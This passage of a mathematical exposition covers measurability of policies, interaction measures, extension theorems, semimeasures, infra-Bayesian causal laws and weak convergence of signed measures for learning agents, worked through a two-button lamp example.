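Allowing more policies fixes this. An *analytic set* is a projection of a Borel set. Every analytic set is *universally measurable*, meaning that for each distribution p, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of p-probability zero. Every distribution therefore assigns it a probability.

Bertsekas's selection theorem applies to costs g for which every set {g < c} is analytic. If the infimum is finite everywhere, then for every ε > 0 some universally measurable policy attains the infimum wherever an action attains it, and comes within ε elsewhere. The sets {J₁ < c} are then also analytic, and the same holds for the average of J₁ under a Borel kernel, so the argument can be repeated for earlier stages. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974), in *The Optimal Reward*, had found that games of n moves have ε-optimal strategies that are measurable for the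 σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. According to *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming*, other researchers had obtained some of these results, or weaker versions, using only Borel policies.

An agent with a single belief p about x needs only Borel policies, since any universally measurable policy agrees with a Borel one except on a set of p-probability zero. If the agent has a set of beliefs instead, the exceptions can matter. Suppose it knows only that x lies in the projection of B, so that its set of beliefs includes a point mass at every point of the projection. Then every Borel policy has a worst-case loss of 1, but some universally measurable policy has a worst-case loss of 0.

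Worst-case planning over several stages also alternates minima with maxima. Minimisation keeps the sets {g < c} analytic, but maximisation may not, because the complement of an analytic set need not be analytic. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) proves optimality results for a class of minimax problems, assuming the axiom of analytic determinacy. This axiom, which does not follow from the usual axioms of set theory, states that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind whose winning set is analytic.

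#### How continuity helps

Suppose actions come from [0, 1] and the cost is Borel measurable in the reading and continuous in the action. Then the lowest cost over [0, c] is the infimum over the rational actions in [0, c], so it is a Borel function of the reading. The smallest best action is at most c exactly when this lowest cost equals the lowest cost over all of [0, 1], so choosing the smallest best action is a Borel policy. For other compact metric action spaces, we can use a theorem that Tserunyan states for every Polish space, which gives a Borel rule for choosing a point from each nonempty closed set.

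The readings must still form a standard Borel space. Burgess and Maitra (1992), in *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, construct a one-stage problem on a state space that is only separable and metric. The problem is compact and upper semicontinuous, and every state has an optimal action, but no Borel measurable function selects an optimal action in every state.

### Turning randomised policies into deterministic ones

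Infinite action spaces arise even for the two-button agent if we treat randomisation as an action. In Gelb's encoding, the agent chooses a distribution over A, a random number generator draws an action from it, and the new observation consists of the draw and the original observation. The action space becomes ΔA and the observation space becomes A×O. If the agent in μ₁ chooses the fair distribution, it observes L1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, L0 with probability 0.1, and R1 and R0 with probability 0.25 each. The policy of always choosing the fair distribution is deterministic, and it produces the sequence L1 L1 L0 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016, the same probability as for an agent that tosses a fair coin before each press.

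The generator is now part of the environment, so a hypothesis can describe a faulty or insecure one. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever an opponent fails to guess its next press. A private fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If the opponent can shift the generator's probabilities by up to 0.1, it can guess R and raise the probability of R to 0.6, which reduces the guarantee to 0.4. If the opponent sees the draw before guessing, the guarantee is 0. A theory that starts from randomised policies rules out the last two cases by assuming the environment can't reach the agent's source of randomness.

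Gelb notes that an infinite action space is typically not a problem as long as it is compact Polish. For two buttons, ΔA is the interval of possible probabilities of R, which is compact and Polish. If O is also finite, the policy space is a countable product of copies of ΔA, so it is compact Polish too. Pain proves that ΔA is compact whenever A is, which covers a heater with settings from 0 to 1. If the settings have no upper limit, ΔA is not compact, because the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … have no convergent subsequence, and no action maximizes a utility that keeps rising with the setting.

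When observations are continuous, a sequence of policies may have no subsequence that converges at every observation, even if the observations are bounded and A is finite. For example, let the first reading be a number between 0 and 1, and let πₙ then press R if the reading's n-th binary digit is 1 and L otherwise. For any subsequence of these policies, some reading has digits that alternate along the subsequence's indices, so the subsequence does not converge at that reading. If the reading is uniformly distributed, the joint distribution of reading and press still converges weakly to that of an agent that ignores the reading and tosses a fair coin. This convergence depends on the agent's belief about the reading and can fail if the agent is certain of a particular value.

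### When observations are not compact

The simplest remedy is to bound the sensor by replacing every reading below −50 with −50 and every reading above 150 with 150. O then becomes a compact interval, and the history space is compact whenever A is. This clipping is continuous, unlike rounding to whole degrees, which sends 19.499 to 19 and 19.501 to 20. Clipping loses the differences among readings below −50 and among readings above 150, but a physical thermometer has a limited range too.

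We could instead compactify O by adding points. The arctangent maps the real line onto a bounded open interval, whose two missing endpoints become the readings −∞ and +∞. A similar construction works for any Polish space, because every Polish space is homeomorphic to a closed subset of a countable product of real lines. We apply the arctangent to every coordinate and take the closure. The utility then has to extend continuously to the new points, which fails if, for example, the utility is the sine of the reading. The optimum may also lie at a new point, which is not a possible observation. For example, if a counter shows n, the utility 1 − 1/(n+1) reaches its maximum only at infinity.

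The remaining option is to keep the real line and accept extra conditions. Continuous functions must then be assumed bounded, and even then they might not be uniformly continuous. When Kosoy and Appel extended infradistributions from compact to Polish spaces, they added a condition called compact almost-support, which requires that a compact set account for all but an arbitrarily small part of the belief. This rules out complete ignorance about an unbounded reading. The set of all distributions on the real line includes a point mass at every whole number, so no single bounded interval holds most of the probability for every distribution in the set. The condition does allow complete ignorance about a reading confined to the interval from −50 to 150.

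## Building a probability measure from a policy and an environment

A policy π and an environment μ give probabilities for one step at a time, but utilities and beliefs concern whole destinies. Together they determine the probability of every cylinder set, and an extension theorem then gives a probability to every other event in the σ-algebra. The resulting measure is the *interaction measure*, written μ^π.

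### From single steps to cylinder sets

Suppose the two-button agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first press. After that, it repeats its last press if the lamp lit and tosses the coin again if the lamp stayed dark. In μ₁, where the lamp lights with probability 0.8 after L and 0.5 after R, the history L1 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The agent then presses L for certain, so L1 L1 has probability 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same multiplication gives all 16 histories of length 2:

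| First pair | Probability | then L1 | then L0 | then R1 | then R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| R1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| R0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In each row, the last four numbers add up to the probability of the first pair. This consistency holds at every depth, because the environment's probabilities sum to 1 after each action and the policy's probabilities sum to 1 after each history. We can therefore compute the probability of a clopen event at any depth large enough to determine whether the event occurs. "The lamp lights at step 0" has probability 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, whether we add the probabilities of two histories of length 1 or eight of length 2. "The lamp lights at step 1" requires histories of length at least 2 and has probability 0.6725.

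### Three extension theorems

The clopen events form an *algebra*, a collection that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and finite unions. Suppose a function assigns a finite nonnegative number to each member of an algebra. Suppose also that it is countably additive, meaning that whenever a member is a disjoint union of countably many other members, its number is the sum of theirs. By Carathéodory's theorem, exactly one measure on the generated σ-algebra extends this function. To find the measure of an event, we cover it with countably many members of the algebra, add up their numbers, and take the infimum over all such covers.

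When A and O are finite, countable additivity follows from compactness. If a clopen event is a disjoint union of countably many clopen events, finitely many of them cover it, and the rest must be empty. The infinite sum therefore has only finitely many nonzero terms, and consistency gives additivity for finite sums. The extension also assigns probabilities to events such as "the lamp never lights". In μ₁, the lamp is dark at each step with probability at most 0.5 under any policy, so it is dark for all of the first n steps with probability at most 0.5^n. The event that it never lights is contained in each of these clopen events, so it has probability 0.

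The shortcut fails for the counter that can show any natural number. Some finitely additive functions assign 0 to each number and 1 to the set of all numbers. No measure extends such a function, because a measure's values on the individual numbers would have to add up to 1.

Kolmogorov's theorem covers infinite alphabets. If the possible values at each step form a Polish space, and we have a joint distribution for the first n steps, for each n, that agrees with the next one on the steps they share, then exactly one measure on the infinite product has these joint distributions. To prove countable additivity, it is enough that a decreasing sequence of events E₁, E₂, …, each determined by finitely many steps, has a common point whenever all their probabilities stay above some ε > 0. In a Polish space, every event contains a compact set with almost the same probability. We can choose such a set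 inside each Eₙ so that the total probability lost is below ε/2. Any finite number of the chosen sets then have a point in common, and compactness gives a point common to all of them.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. With the axiom of choice, we can split [0, 1] into countably many disjoint pieces, each of which meets every Borel set of positive length. Let Xₙ be the union of all pieces from the n-th onwards. Suppose that the reading at step n lies in Xₙ, that all readings are equal, and that each reading falls in a Borel set B with probability equal to the length of B. These requirements are consistent for any finite number of steps, since each Xₙ is large enough to carry the uniform distribution. But no number lies in every Xₙ, so the readings cannot all be equal over infinitely many steps, even though the first n readings are equal with probability 1 for every n.

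The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem works for values in any measurable spaces, without topological assumptions, but it requires the joint distributions to come from a kernel for each step. The kernel gives the distribution of the next value after every possible history and depends measurably on that history. The example above has no such kernels. If the reading so far is a number x that lies in Xₙ₋₁ but not in Xₙ, the next reading would have to be x, which is not allowed because x is outside Xₙ.

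The proof again takes decreasing events Eₙ with probabilities above ε. The probability of Eₙ is the average, over the first value, of its conditional probability given that value. These conditional probabilities decrease as n grows, but they can't tend to 0 for every first value, or their average would tend to 0. So for some first value they stay above a positive bound, and we fix that value. Repeating the argument for the second value, the third and so on gives a destiny that lies in every Eₙ.

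Policies and environments are kernels by definition, so this theorem fits learning agents most directly. It is why Majumdar could let observations and actions range over arbitrary measurable spaces. It also gives a measure on the future after every history, even one of probability zero, whereas Kolmogorov's theorem gives only the overall measure. The difference is small on standard Borel spaces, because conditional distributions exist there and turn any consistent family of joint distributions into kernels.

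### Separating the policy from the environment

In the product for a history, we can collect the policy's factors and the environment's factors separately. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write the result as

μ^π(h) = π(actions ‖ observations) × μ(observations ‖ actions),

where the double bar means that we hold the sequence after it fixed. (Their observations include rewards.) For L0 R1 in the example, the policy part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the environment part is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and their product is the 0.025 in the table.

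The policy part, here 0.25, is the probability that the agent would press L and then R if someone had fixed the observations in advance. It differs from the conditional probability of those actions given the observations. The observations "dark, then lit" have total probability 0.04 + 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.2275, so the conditional probability that the agent pressed L and then R is 0.025 / 0.2275, or about 0.11. This is below 0.25 because a dark lamp at step 0 is evidence that the agent pressed R.

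When we compare two environments on the same history, the policy part cancels. After L0 R1, the environment part is 0.1 in μ₁ and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in μ₂, so an agent that began with equal weights now gives μ₁ a probability of 0.2, whatever policy led to those presses.

For a fixed policy, the interaction measure is *affine* in the environment part, meaning that a weighted average of environment parts gives the same weighted average of the corresponding interaction measures. This holds for cylinder sets by the formula above, and for all other events because the extension is unique. The maximin theorems discussed later depend on this property.

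The measure is not affine in the one-step probabilities. Under "always L", the history L1 L1 has probability 0.64 in μ₁ and 0.25 in μ₂, which average to 0.445. If we average the one-step probabilities instead, the lamp lights with probability 0.65 at each step, so L1 L1 has probability 0.65² = 0.4225.

### Priors over environments

A *Bayesian mixture* of countably many environments ν, with prior weights w_ν, has the environment part

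ξ(observations ‖ actions) = Σ w_ν ν(observations ‖ actions).

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent one-step form. The mixture predicts the next observation by averaging the environments' predictions with their current posterior weights, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. With equal weights on μ₁ and μ₂, the first press of L lights the lamp with probability 0.65. After L1, a second press lights it with probability about 0.685, because the weight of μ₁ has risen. The product of the two probabilities is 0.445, as before. The mixture is therefore itself an environment, and its response depends on the past even though neither μ₁ nor μ₂ has any memory.

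The Ionescu-Tulcea construction can include a prior over uncountably many environments by adding a first step that draws the environment. For the agent that used Laplace's rule, this step draws the lamp's probability p uniformly from [0, 1]. The history L1 then has probability 1/2, and L1 L1 has probability 1/3, the integral of p². A second light after a first therefore has probability 2/3, matching Laplace's rule. The construction requires only that each environment's probabilities depend measurably on p.

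Under any policy, the mixture gives every event at least w_ν times the probability that ν gives it. For example, with equal weights on μ₁ and μ₂, an event that is certain in μ₁ has probability at least 0.5 in the mixture, even if it concerns infinitely many steps. This inequality implies, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, that the predictions converge in total variation distance. Meulemans and colleagues define that distance from the probabilities of the next k steps, letting k grow. This gives the same distance as comparing all events, because clopen events approximate every event arbitrarily closely in probability.

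### Environments that may stop

So far we have assumed that an observation follows every action. Universal AI, the theory that includes AIXI, uses computer programs as hypotheses, and a program may halt or run forever without producing another observation. No algorithm can decide which programs do this. The theory therefore works with *semimeasures*, in which the probabilities of a history's one-step continuations may add up to less than the probability of the history itself.

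The missing amount is the probability that the sequence stops there. Wyeth and Hutter use Carathéodory's theorem to show that exactly one probability measure P on the set of all finite and infinite sequences fits this interpretation. Meulemans and colleagues get an equivalent measure by adding a "stopped" symbol, which is assigned the missing probability and then repeats forever. With a finite alphabet, this construction needs no new extension theorem because the enlarged alphabet is also finite.

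Assigning probabilities to events that contain only infinite sequences is harder, because a sequence that stops belongs to no such event. Wyeth and Hutter add the probability of stopping after a finite sequence x to an event's probability only if every infinite continuation of x belongs to that event. In their simplest example, a sequence of bits is empty with probability 1/2 and otherwise consists of infinitely many fair coin tosses. The events "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" each get probability 1/4, but their union, the set of all infinite sequences, gets 1. This function is not additive, so expected utility no longer has an obvious meaning.

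#### Death, ignorance or a defect

One reading treats the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. The agent then also needs a utility for finite histories, usually the reward collected so far. Another reading treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, its *core*, which contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each member of the core in effect distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. The lowest expected utility in the core equals the *Choquet integral*, which extends the ordinary integral to non-additive set functions. For a nonnegative utility u, it is the integral of the semimeasure's value on the event u ≥ b over all thresholds b ≥ 0.

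In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives reward 1 and action 2 gives reward 2, but action 2 also ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 has value 1. If stopping means death, with no further reward, the value V of always choosing action 2 satisfies V = ½(1 + V/2). This gives V = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. Suppose instead that stopping means ignorance, that every possible reward is 1 or 2, and that the agent evaluates the worst continuation, which gives reward 1 forever. Then V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½, which gives V = 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

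The two readings agree if all rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then adds nothing. In the lamp example, being dead has the same utility as watching a lamp that stays dark forever. With negative rewards, death has higher utility than the worst continuation because it ends the losses.

A third option, *Solomonoff normalisation*, treats the missing probability as a defect and rescales the one-step probabilities after each history so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment this removes the danger, so always choosing 2 is worth 2. Normalisation is also not affine. Suppose one environment always lights the lamp, while another stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it dark. An equal mixture gives "lit" probability 1/2 and "dark" 1/4, which normalisation turns into 2/3 and 1/3. If we normalise first and then mix, "lit" and "dark"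 each get 1/2.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also find that the ignorance reading has better computational properties. If a program can approximate a continuous, nonnegative utility and the semimeasure from below, it can also approximate the worst-case value from below. Under the death reading, approximating the value from below can fail when rewards are negative. This makes the ignorance reading more convenient, but it isn't evidence that the reading is true of an agent's world.

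Ebtekar and Cohen treat the value of missing rewards as a design choice. Their agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted value falls too low. By default, it assigns a missing reward the value 0, but they also describe a variant in which every missing reward counts as a large loss −L. They identify this variant as a case of the Choquet integral. With this penalty, the agent avoids situations in which it gives much weight to hypotheses that stop making predictions.

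### Crisp causal laws

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows for a set E of environments. For each policy π, every environment μ in E produces an interaction measure μ^π. A *crisp causal law* is the map Λ that sends each π to the closed convex hull of these measures, which is a credal set over destinies.

In the lamp example, R lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and L with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.9. If p is unknown but fixed, "always L" gives exactly one light in the first two steps with probability 2p(1−p), which lies between 0.18 and 0.5. If L's probability may depend on the history, the range widens to between 0.12 and 0.84. The minimum occurs when L lights the lamp with probability 0.9 on the first step, then on the second step with probability 0.9 if the first was light and 0.3 if it was dark. The two laws differ even though they allow the same probabilities at each step. For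 "always R", both laws give a credal set with a single member.

We can form the convex hull of the environment parts once for all policies. Since interaction measures are affine in the environment part, a mixture of μ₁^π and μ₂^π is the interaction measure of the corresponding mixture of μ₁ and μ₂, and this mixture does not depend on π. When A and O are finite, a closed convex set of environment parts gives a closed convex set of measures for each policy, so no further closure is needed.

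Not every map from policies to credal sets is a causal law. If two policies agree on all histories shorter than n, then each environment gives histories of length n the same probabilities under both policies, so the two credal sets must also agree on those histories. This rules out a lamp that lights at step 0 exactly when the agent's policy would press R at step 1. It is also the main reason causal laws are continuous, as the next section explains.

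### Infinite products of worst-case kernels

We can also build a belief about destinies from sets of distributions for single steps. An *infrakernel* K assigns to each point x an infradistribution, which gives a worst-case expectation K(x)(f) for every bounded continuous function f. If h is the infradistribution for x, the *semidirect product* of h and K describes x and the next value y together:

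(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

The inner expectation is the worst case over y given x, and the outer one is the worst case over x. Take the lamp under "always L", where the probability of a light is between 0.3 and 0.9 and can change at every step, and let f be 1 if exactly one of two steps is lit and 0 otherwise. After a light, f is 1 only if the next step is dark, which has probability at least 0.1. After a dark step, f is 1 only if the next step is lit, which has probability at least 0.3. The worst case at step 0 therefore makes a light as likely as possible, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12. This matches the law in which the probability may depend on the history. The law with a fixed unknown probability p is not a product of this kind, because both steps must use the same p.

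For infinitely many steps, Kosoy and Appel first turn f into a function of finitely many values. They choose a nonempty compact set of possible values for each later step and replace f by its infimum over those later values. They then apply the finite product and let the number of steps grow. The limit does not depend on the choice of compact sets, which can even be single points. When A and O are finite, this follows from uniform approximation, because beyond a certain depth no choice of later values changes f by more than ε. On general Polish spaces, they build compact sets that account for all but ε/2 of the belief about the next step, all but ε/4 of the belief about the one after it, and so on, so that the total error stays below ε.

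The theorem assumes that every kernel returns constants unchanged, meaning K(x)(c) = c for every real number c. If f depends only on the first step, it is a constant for every later kernel, and later steps should not change its value. The general conditions on infradistributions fix only the values of the constants 0 and 1. For example, K(f) = min(2E[f], 1), where E is an ordinary expectation, is a valid infradistribution, but it sends 0.1 to 0.2. Ten such kernels in a row send 0.001 to 1. In the limit, every positive constant is sent to 1 and 0 is still sent to 0, so the limit is discontinuous at 0 and is not an infradistribution. Credal sets always return constants unchanged because every member has total probability 1.

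Kosoy and Appel did not know at first whether the assumption was necessary. A later version of the theorem weakens it, requiring only that K(x)(c) is at least c and that K(x)(f) never changes by more than the largest change in f. The value of a function of finitely many steps then never falls as more kernels are added to the product.

If every kernel returns constants unchanged, projecting the infinite product onto its first n steps gives the finite product for those steps. This is the counterpart of the consistency check on cylinder sets. When A and O are finite, no other infradistribution has the same projections. Any two infradistributions with these projections agree on functions that depend on only finitely many steps, and such functions uniformly approximate every continuous function. Since the value of an infradistribution changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the function,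 the two must agree on every continuous function.

For ordinary probabilities, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires only measurable kernels, but infrakernels must also be continuous. An infradistribution is defined only on continuous functions, so the inner expectation must be a continuous function of x for the outer one to be defined. If A and O are finite, there are finitely many histories of each length, so the condition holds automatically. If the observations are thermometer readings on a continuous scale, the condition excludes some hypotheses, such as one in which an alarm is certain to sound at 30 degrees or more and never sounds below that.

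## Signed measures, continuous functions and weak convergence

Whether a hypothesis is continuous depends on which beliefs count as close. We can compare two beliefs by subtracting one from the other. Like a belief, the difference is countably additive and assigns a finite real number to every event, but some of these numbers may be negative. Such a function is called a *signed measure*.

### Splitting a signed measure into two parts

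Suppose the agent always presses L. In μ₁ this lights the lamp with probability 0.8 and in μ₂ with probability 0.5, so only four histories of length 2 are possible. Subtracting their probabilities gives a signed measure m:

| | L1 L1 | L1 L0 | L0 L1 | L0 L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| μ₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| m | 0.39 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| m⁺ | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
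| m⁻ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The *Hahn decomposition* divides the space into an event P, none of whose subsets has negative measure, and its complement N, none of whose subsets has positive measure. Here P contains only L1 L1. The *Jordan decomposition* writes m as m⁺ − m⁻, where m⁺ is the restriction of m to P and m⁻ is the restriction of −m to N. Both are nonnegative measures. Other pairs of nonnegative measures also have the difference m, but the measures in those pairs overlap. For example, the two beliefs we started with share a probability of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.61. Removing the shared part from each leaves m⁺ and m⁻, with mass 0.39 each.

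Single destinies usually have measure zero, so we can't sort the points of the history space one by one. Let s be the supremum of m(E) over all events E, which is finite, and choose events Eₙ with m(Eₙ) > s − 2^(−n). For any events E and F, m(E ∩ F) = m(E) + m(F) − m(E ∪ F), and the last term is at most s. An intersection therefore falls short of s by at most the sum of the two shortfalls. Let P be the event that all but finitely many of the Eₙ occur. Since the shortfalls have a finite sum, m(P) = s. No event inside P has negative measure and no event disjoint from P has positive measure, because removing the first from P or adding the second to it would give a set with measure above s.

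In the original infra-Bayesian posts, Kosoy and Appel use a different sign convention, m = m⁺ + m⁻, where m⁻ is negative.

### The total variation norm

The *total variation norm* of m is ‖m‖ = m⁺(X) + m⁻(X), where X is the whole space. In the example it is 0.78. If m is the difference of two probability measures, m⁺ and m⁻ have equal mass, so the norm is twice the total variation distance between the two measures.

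As we look at more steps, the two lamps become easier to tell apart. The total variation distance between the distributions of the first n steps is 0.3 for n = 1, 0.39 for n = 2, about 0.71 for n = 10 and more than 0.99 for n = 100. Over whole destinies it is 1. We can take P to be the event "in the long run the lamp lights 80% of the time", which has probability 1 under μ₁ and 0 under μ₂. The two beliefs are therefore concentrated on disjoint events, so they are the Jordan parts of their difference.

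With this norm, the finite signed measures form a *Banach space*, a normed vector space in which every Cauchy sequence converges. If measures mₙ form a Cauchy sequence in norm, the numbers mₙ(E) converge uniformly over all events E. This uniformity lets us exchange the limit with an infinite sum, so the limit is countably additive.

The space is not separable. For each p between 0 and 1, consider the belief that L lights the lamp with probability p independently at every step. Any two of these beliefs assign probability 1 to different long-run frequencies, so their difference has norm 2. By the triangle inequality, no hypothesis is at distance less than 1 from two of them, so a countable list of hypotheses can come that close for only countably many values of p. An agent that needs closeness in total variation therefore can't approximate every lamp in this family with a countable list, even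 though a list of the rational values of p seems good enough for most purposes.

### Continuous functionals are signed measures

A utility function assigns each belief a number, the expected utility under that belief. We can also fix the belief and let the utility function vary. Let C(X) be the space of continuous real functions on a compact metric space X, where the norm of a function is its largest absolute value. A signed measure m on X defines a map φ from C(X) to the real numbers by φ(f) = ∫ f dm. This map is a *linear functional*, meaning that it preserves sums and scalar multiples. It is continuous because |φ(f)| is at most ‖m‖ times the norm of f.

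The *Riesz–Markov theorem*, also known as the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, states that every continuous linear functional φ on C(X) is integration against exactly one finite signed measure m, and that the norm of φ equals ‖m‖ (Delatte, 2023, *Lecture 13. Riesz-Markov-Kakutani representation theorem*). The norm of φ is the supremum of |φ(f)| over continuous functions f with values between −1 and 1. According to the short history in *The Riesz representation in submetric spaces and its probabilistic aspects* (Jakubowski, 2026), Riesz proved the theorem for [0, 1], Saks extended it to compact metric spaces, and Kakutani extended it to all compact spaces.

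#### A proof from cylinder sets

When A and O are finite, the Riesz representation theorem has a short proof on the history space. The indicator function 1_C of a clopen event C is continuous, so the functional φ assigns a number φ(1_C) to each such event, and these numbers are additive because φ is linear. If they are all nonnegative, compactness and Carathéodory's theorem extend them to a measure, as in the construction of the interaction measure.

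If φ is not positive, we first split it into two positive parts. For each clopen event C, let ν⁺(C) be the supremum of φ(1_D) over all clopen events D inside C, and let ν⁻(C) = ν⁺(C) − φ(1_C). Both are nonnegative, additive and finite, so each extends to a measure. Let m be the extension of ν⁺ minus the extension of ν⁻. Integration against m agrees with φ on the indicators of clopen events, and hence on every function that depends on only finitely many steps of the history. These functions uniformly approximate every continuous function, so the integral agrees with φ on all of C(X).

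Garling (1973) complained that textbook proofs of the theorem tend to be long and to use ad hoc methods. He cites a paper by Báez-Duarte on the theorem and Kolmogorov's consistency theorem for Cantor spaces, which the argument above also uses together.

The result for Cantor space implies the theorem for any other nonempty compact metric space X, because X is the image of Cantor space under some continuous map g. For X = [0, 1], g can map each sequence of bits to the number it represents as a binary fraction. Some numbers have two binary expansions, but g need not be injective. A functional on C(X) defines a functional on the functions on Cantor space of the form f∘g, and the Hahn–Banach theorem extends it to all continuous functions on Cantor space without raising its norm. A signed measure on Cantor space represents this extension, and its pushforward under g represents the original functional.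 Majer and Mantegazza, in *A quick proof of the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*, instead prove the theorem for compact metric spaces from Carathéodory's theorem.

#### What the theorem implies for beliefs

If every continuous utility has the same expectation under two beliefs, the beliefs are equal. They therefore assign the same probability to the lamp lighting infinitely often, although the indicator of that event is discontinuous everywhere. However, a small change in the expectations of continuous utilities can change the probability of such a tail event from 0 to 1.

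The supremum in the norm need not be attained. For the two lamps under "always L", functions of the first ten steps with values between −1 and 1 can separate the expectations by up to 1.41, and functions of more steps can bring the difference as close to 2 as we like. For the difference to equal 2, a continuous function would have to equal 1 with probability 1 under μ₁ and −1 with probability 1 under μ₂. But every finite pattern of lights has positive probability under both lamps, so by continuity the function would have to equal both 1 and −1 on the same destinies, which is impossible.

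Compactness matters here because a continuous functional on a non-compact space may not come from any countably additive measure. This problem arises again for expectation functionals on Polish spaces.

### Weak convergence and its names

Signed measures mₙ on a compact space converge *weak-** to m if ∫ f dmₙ converges to ∫ f dm for every continuous f. This is called *weak convergence* in probability theory and in most of the infra-Bayesian literature. In functional analysis, weak convergence is a stronger condition, which requires convergence under every norm-continuous linear functional on the space of signed measures. For any event E, the map from m to m(E) is such a functional, so the stronger condition implies that mₙ(E) converges to m(E) for every event E, including tail events.

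Terminology varies on spaces that are not compact. Herdegen, Liang and Shelley (2022), in *Vague and weak convergence of signed measures*, call convergence *weak* if it holds for all bounded continuous functions, and note that others call this "narrow". They call convergence *vague* if it holds for continuous functions that vanish outside a compact set. *The space of invariant measures for countable Markov shifts* (2019), which studies sequences over an infinite alphabet, uses "weak*" for what Herdegen and colleagues call weak. These conditions coincide on a compact space, because every continuous function there is bounded and vanishes outside a compact set, namely the whole space.

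Signed measures, unlike probability measures, can converge weakly to zero while their norms stay constant and nonzero. Let hₙ be the destiny in which the agent always presses L and the lamp lights only at step n, and let h be the same destiny except that the lamp never lights. The signed measure that puts mass 1 on h and −1 on hₙ converges weakly to zero, because f(h) − f(hₙ) tends to 0 for every continuous f, but its norm is 2 for every n. Herdegen and colleagues give the same example on the real line, with the points 0 and 1/n.

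Let signed measures mₙ on a compact space converge weakly to m. Their positive and negative parts can cancel in the limit, so the total variation norm ‖m‖ can be less than the lower limit of ‖mₙ‖, but never greater. The positive and negative parts of mₙ converge weakly to those of m exactly when the upper limit of ‖mₙ‖ is at most ‖m‖. This always holds for nonnegative measures, because their norm is the integral of the constant function 1, which is continuous.

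Infra-Bayesian theory uses the fact that negative mass can cancel in a weak limit but can't increase. Kosoy and Appel work with pairs consisting of a signed measure and a number b, where b must be at least the mass of the negative part, so the condition still holds in a weak limit of such pairs.

### Which probabilities converge

Weak convergence is a statement about expectations, but it also has consequences for the probabilities of events. The *portmanteau theorem* lists several conditions on probability measures μₙ and μ that are each equivalent to weak convergence:

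- for every open event, μ gives it at most the lower limit of the probabilities that μₙ gives it;
- for every closed event, μ gives it at least the upper limit of those probabilities;
- for every event whose boundary has probability 0 under μ, the probabilities converge to the one under μ.

The *boundary* of an event consists of the destinies that are arbitrarily close both to the event and to its complement. Let the belief μₙ assign probability 1 to hₙ, a destiny where the lamp lights only at step n. These beliefs converge weakly to the belief that assigns probability 1 to h, where the lamp never lights. The open event "the lamp lights at some point" has probability 1 under every μₙ and 0 under the limit, which the first condition permits. The boundary of this event consists of the destinies where the lamp never lights, so the limit assigns probability 1 to the boundary.

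If the limit is μ₁ under "always L" instead, that boundary has probability 0, so the probability that the lamp lights at some point converges to 1 for any beliefs that converge weakly to this limit. The boundary of the event "the lamp lights infinitely often" is the whole history space, so the third condition never applies to that event.

#### Checking cylinder sets is enough

Cylinder sets are clopen and so have empty boundary, which means that weak convergence implies convergence of their probabilities. The converse also holds when A and O are finite. For any continuous f and ε > 0, there is a function g that depends on only finitely many steps of the history and is within ε of f everywhere. The expectation of g is a finite sum of cylinder probabilities with fixed coefficients, so it converges, and replacing g by f changes each expectation by at most ε.

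Weak convergence is therefore equivalent to the convergence of countably many numbers, the measures of the cylinder sets. If C₁, C₂, … is a list of these sets, the sum of 2^(−k) |μ(C_k) − ν(C_k)| is a metric for weak convergence, which *The space of invariant measures for countable Markov shifts* also uses. Let d_T be the total variation distance between two beliefs about the first T steps. Equivalently, beliefs converge weakly if d_T tends to 0 for each fixed T, and they converge in total variation if d_T tends to 0 uniformly over all T.

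With infinitely many possible observations, the cylinder test still works for probability measures, provided the limit is also a probability measure. *The space of invariant measures for countable Markov shifts* proves this with the portmanteau theorem. Every open event is a countable union of disjoint cylinder sets, and finitely many of them hold almost all of its probability under the limit μ. The probability of this finite union converges, which gives the theorem's condition for open events. The proviso is necessary because, if a counter is certain to show n at every step, the probability of each cylinder set that fixes at least one observation tends to 0 as n grows, and no probability measure is the limit.

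Signed measures also need bounded norms for convergence on every cylinder set to imply weak convergence. For each n, put mass γ^(−n) on h and −γ^(−n) on hₙ. Any given cylinder set contains both destinies or neither once n is large, so its measure is eventually 0. But the discounted lamp utility is 0 at h and (1−γ)γ^n at hₙ, so its integral is −(1−γ) for every n, and the measures do not converge weakly.

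### A deviation that comes later and later

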